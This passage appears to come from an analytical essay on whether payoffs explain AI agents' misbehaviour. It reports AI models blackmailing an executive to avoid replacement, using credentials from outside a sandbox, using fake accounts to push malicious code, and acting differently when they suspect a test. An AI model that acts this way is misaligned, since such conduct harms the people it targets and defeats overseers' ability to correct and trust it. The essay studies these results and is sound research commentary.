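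Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games with five commercial models, in five languages. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

Changing only the size of the payoffs substantially changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions in different models. The instructions also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the instructions called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if the instructions called them cooperative.

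Some of this could still be sensible, because, as Han and colleagues point out, the prediction holds only for an agent that cares only about the penalties. Suppose an agent also values loyalty, and betraying its partner always feels as bad as a penalty of 3. Betrayal saves it 2 points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner betrays. If all penalties are halved, betrayal saves 1 or 2, so in a single round the agent should cooperate whatever its partner does. If they are doubled, betrayal saves 4 or 8, so the agent should betray whatever its partner does.

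This could explain why one model cooperates less as the numbers grow, but it does not easily explain why another cooperates more, and it doesn't explain why calling a model selfish makes it more cooperative at small scales. The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language, though part of that may be an artefact, because the Arabic and Chinese instructions listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

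The experiment helps in interpreting the others, although the prisoner's dilemma is not a contest over power and each model played only against itself. If a model reacts to changes in the numbers that leave the game the same, a shift in its behaviour when payoffs change isn't enough to show that it weighed them. A researcher would need to show that it responds to the ratios that matter and ignores the units.

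### A threat, a conflict or neither

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran "agentic misalignment" tests that varied an agent's situation. Each of 16 models managed the email of a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. When the agent's goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

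The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. For some models, either one was enough to produce harmful behaviour. When neither was present, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

These results fit the payoff account better than those of the food experiment. The takeover inequality compares an attempt with the agent's best peaceful option, B. Both the threat and the conflict lower B, and misbehaviour became more common when either was present. But the researchers deliberately left the models few milder ways to protect their goals, so the rates do not indicate how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

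Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it believed the scenario. Asked to consider first whether the scenario was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model that thinks the executive is fictional has no reason to expect him to shut it down, so it has less to gain from blackmail. It may also behave better because it thinks it is being watched. The figures don't separate these explanations. The model also reached its own conclusion in each run, so something else about the runs could have affected both its belief and its behaviour.

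### Different models in the same sandbox

AI models can behave very differently in the same situation, which suggests that payoffs alone do not determine their behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a test that Anthropic reported in November 2026. The test used a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to contain an agent's actions). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

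Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 five months later. Both had the same opportunities in the sandbox, so the most natural explanation for the twelvefold difference is that training changed what the model was willing to do. The food experiment also suggests that models differ in their willingness to act, since five of the eight never attacked although the rules gave all of them the same reason to. Similarly, funnel-web spiders from two habitats still behaved differently after Hedrick and Riechert raised them on the same diet.

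Payoffs may still explain part of the difference. Training may have given the newer model stronger scruples, which lower S, the value it places on success. Mythos 5.2 may also have had less to gain from outside files, because a more capable model may need them less often to finish the task.

Mythos 5's behaviour also extended beyond simulations. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes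 one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The prize was only the answer to an exercise, so an agent that gives little weight to harm can cause it for a small gain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames inadequate security and two faults in Anthropic's models: a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model persuades itself that what it wants to do is acceptable. Motivated reasoning lowers the apparent cost of an action without changing the action.

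In these cases the agents gained access to finish a task, which is a small-scale example of the instrumental behaviour Omohundro predicted. There is little sign that they wanted power for purposes of their own. For Mythos 5.1, the version between the two in the sandbox comparison, Anthropic reported incidents in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and said that they served the user's task and not an independent goal. It found no long-term strategic deception, but a model that was good at hiding its aims would produce the same result, because monitoring can only detect what it is able to recognise.

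### Agents that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better in the sandbox partly because it recognised that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from recognising tests rather than from better training.

Anthropic has tried to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested, using the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. In its audits, an investigator examines this activity, and a second model judges whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, compares the results. The judge found this influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or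 no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A rough calculation shows how much test awareness could matter. If awareness was as common in the sandbox as in the audits, and Mythos 5.2 never went outside when it was aware of a test, then its entire 3.1% came from the other 57% of scenarios, where its rate was about 5.4%. If it would have behaved the same way everywhere without that awareness, its true rate is 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. Its true rate would reach 39% only if, without that awareness, it would have gone outside in about 83% of the scenarios in which it suspected a test.

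That seems unlikely, so training probably accounts for much of the improvement. But the audits and the sandbox are different tests, and a model may be most suspicious where the temptation is most obvious. Researchers could learn more by making the same scenarios look more or less realistic, or by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion, and then measuring the rate again.

The small stakes in these experiments are harder to fix. The agents competed for 20 steps of simulated life, a lower hypothetical penalty or the answer to an exercise. Nobody can safely offer an agent a real chance of lasting power to see whether it accepts. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from small prizes to very large ones, and the models that Han and colleagues tested behaved inconsistently even when the larger prizes were only hypothetical.
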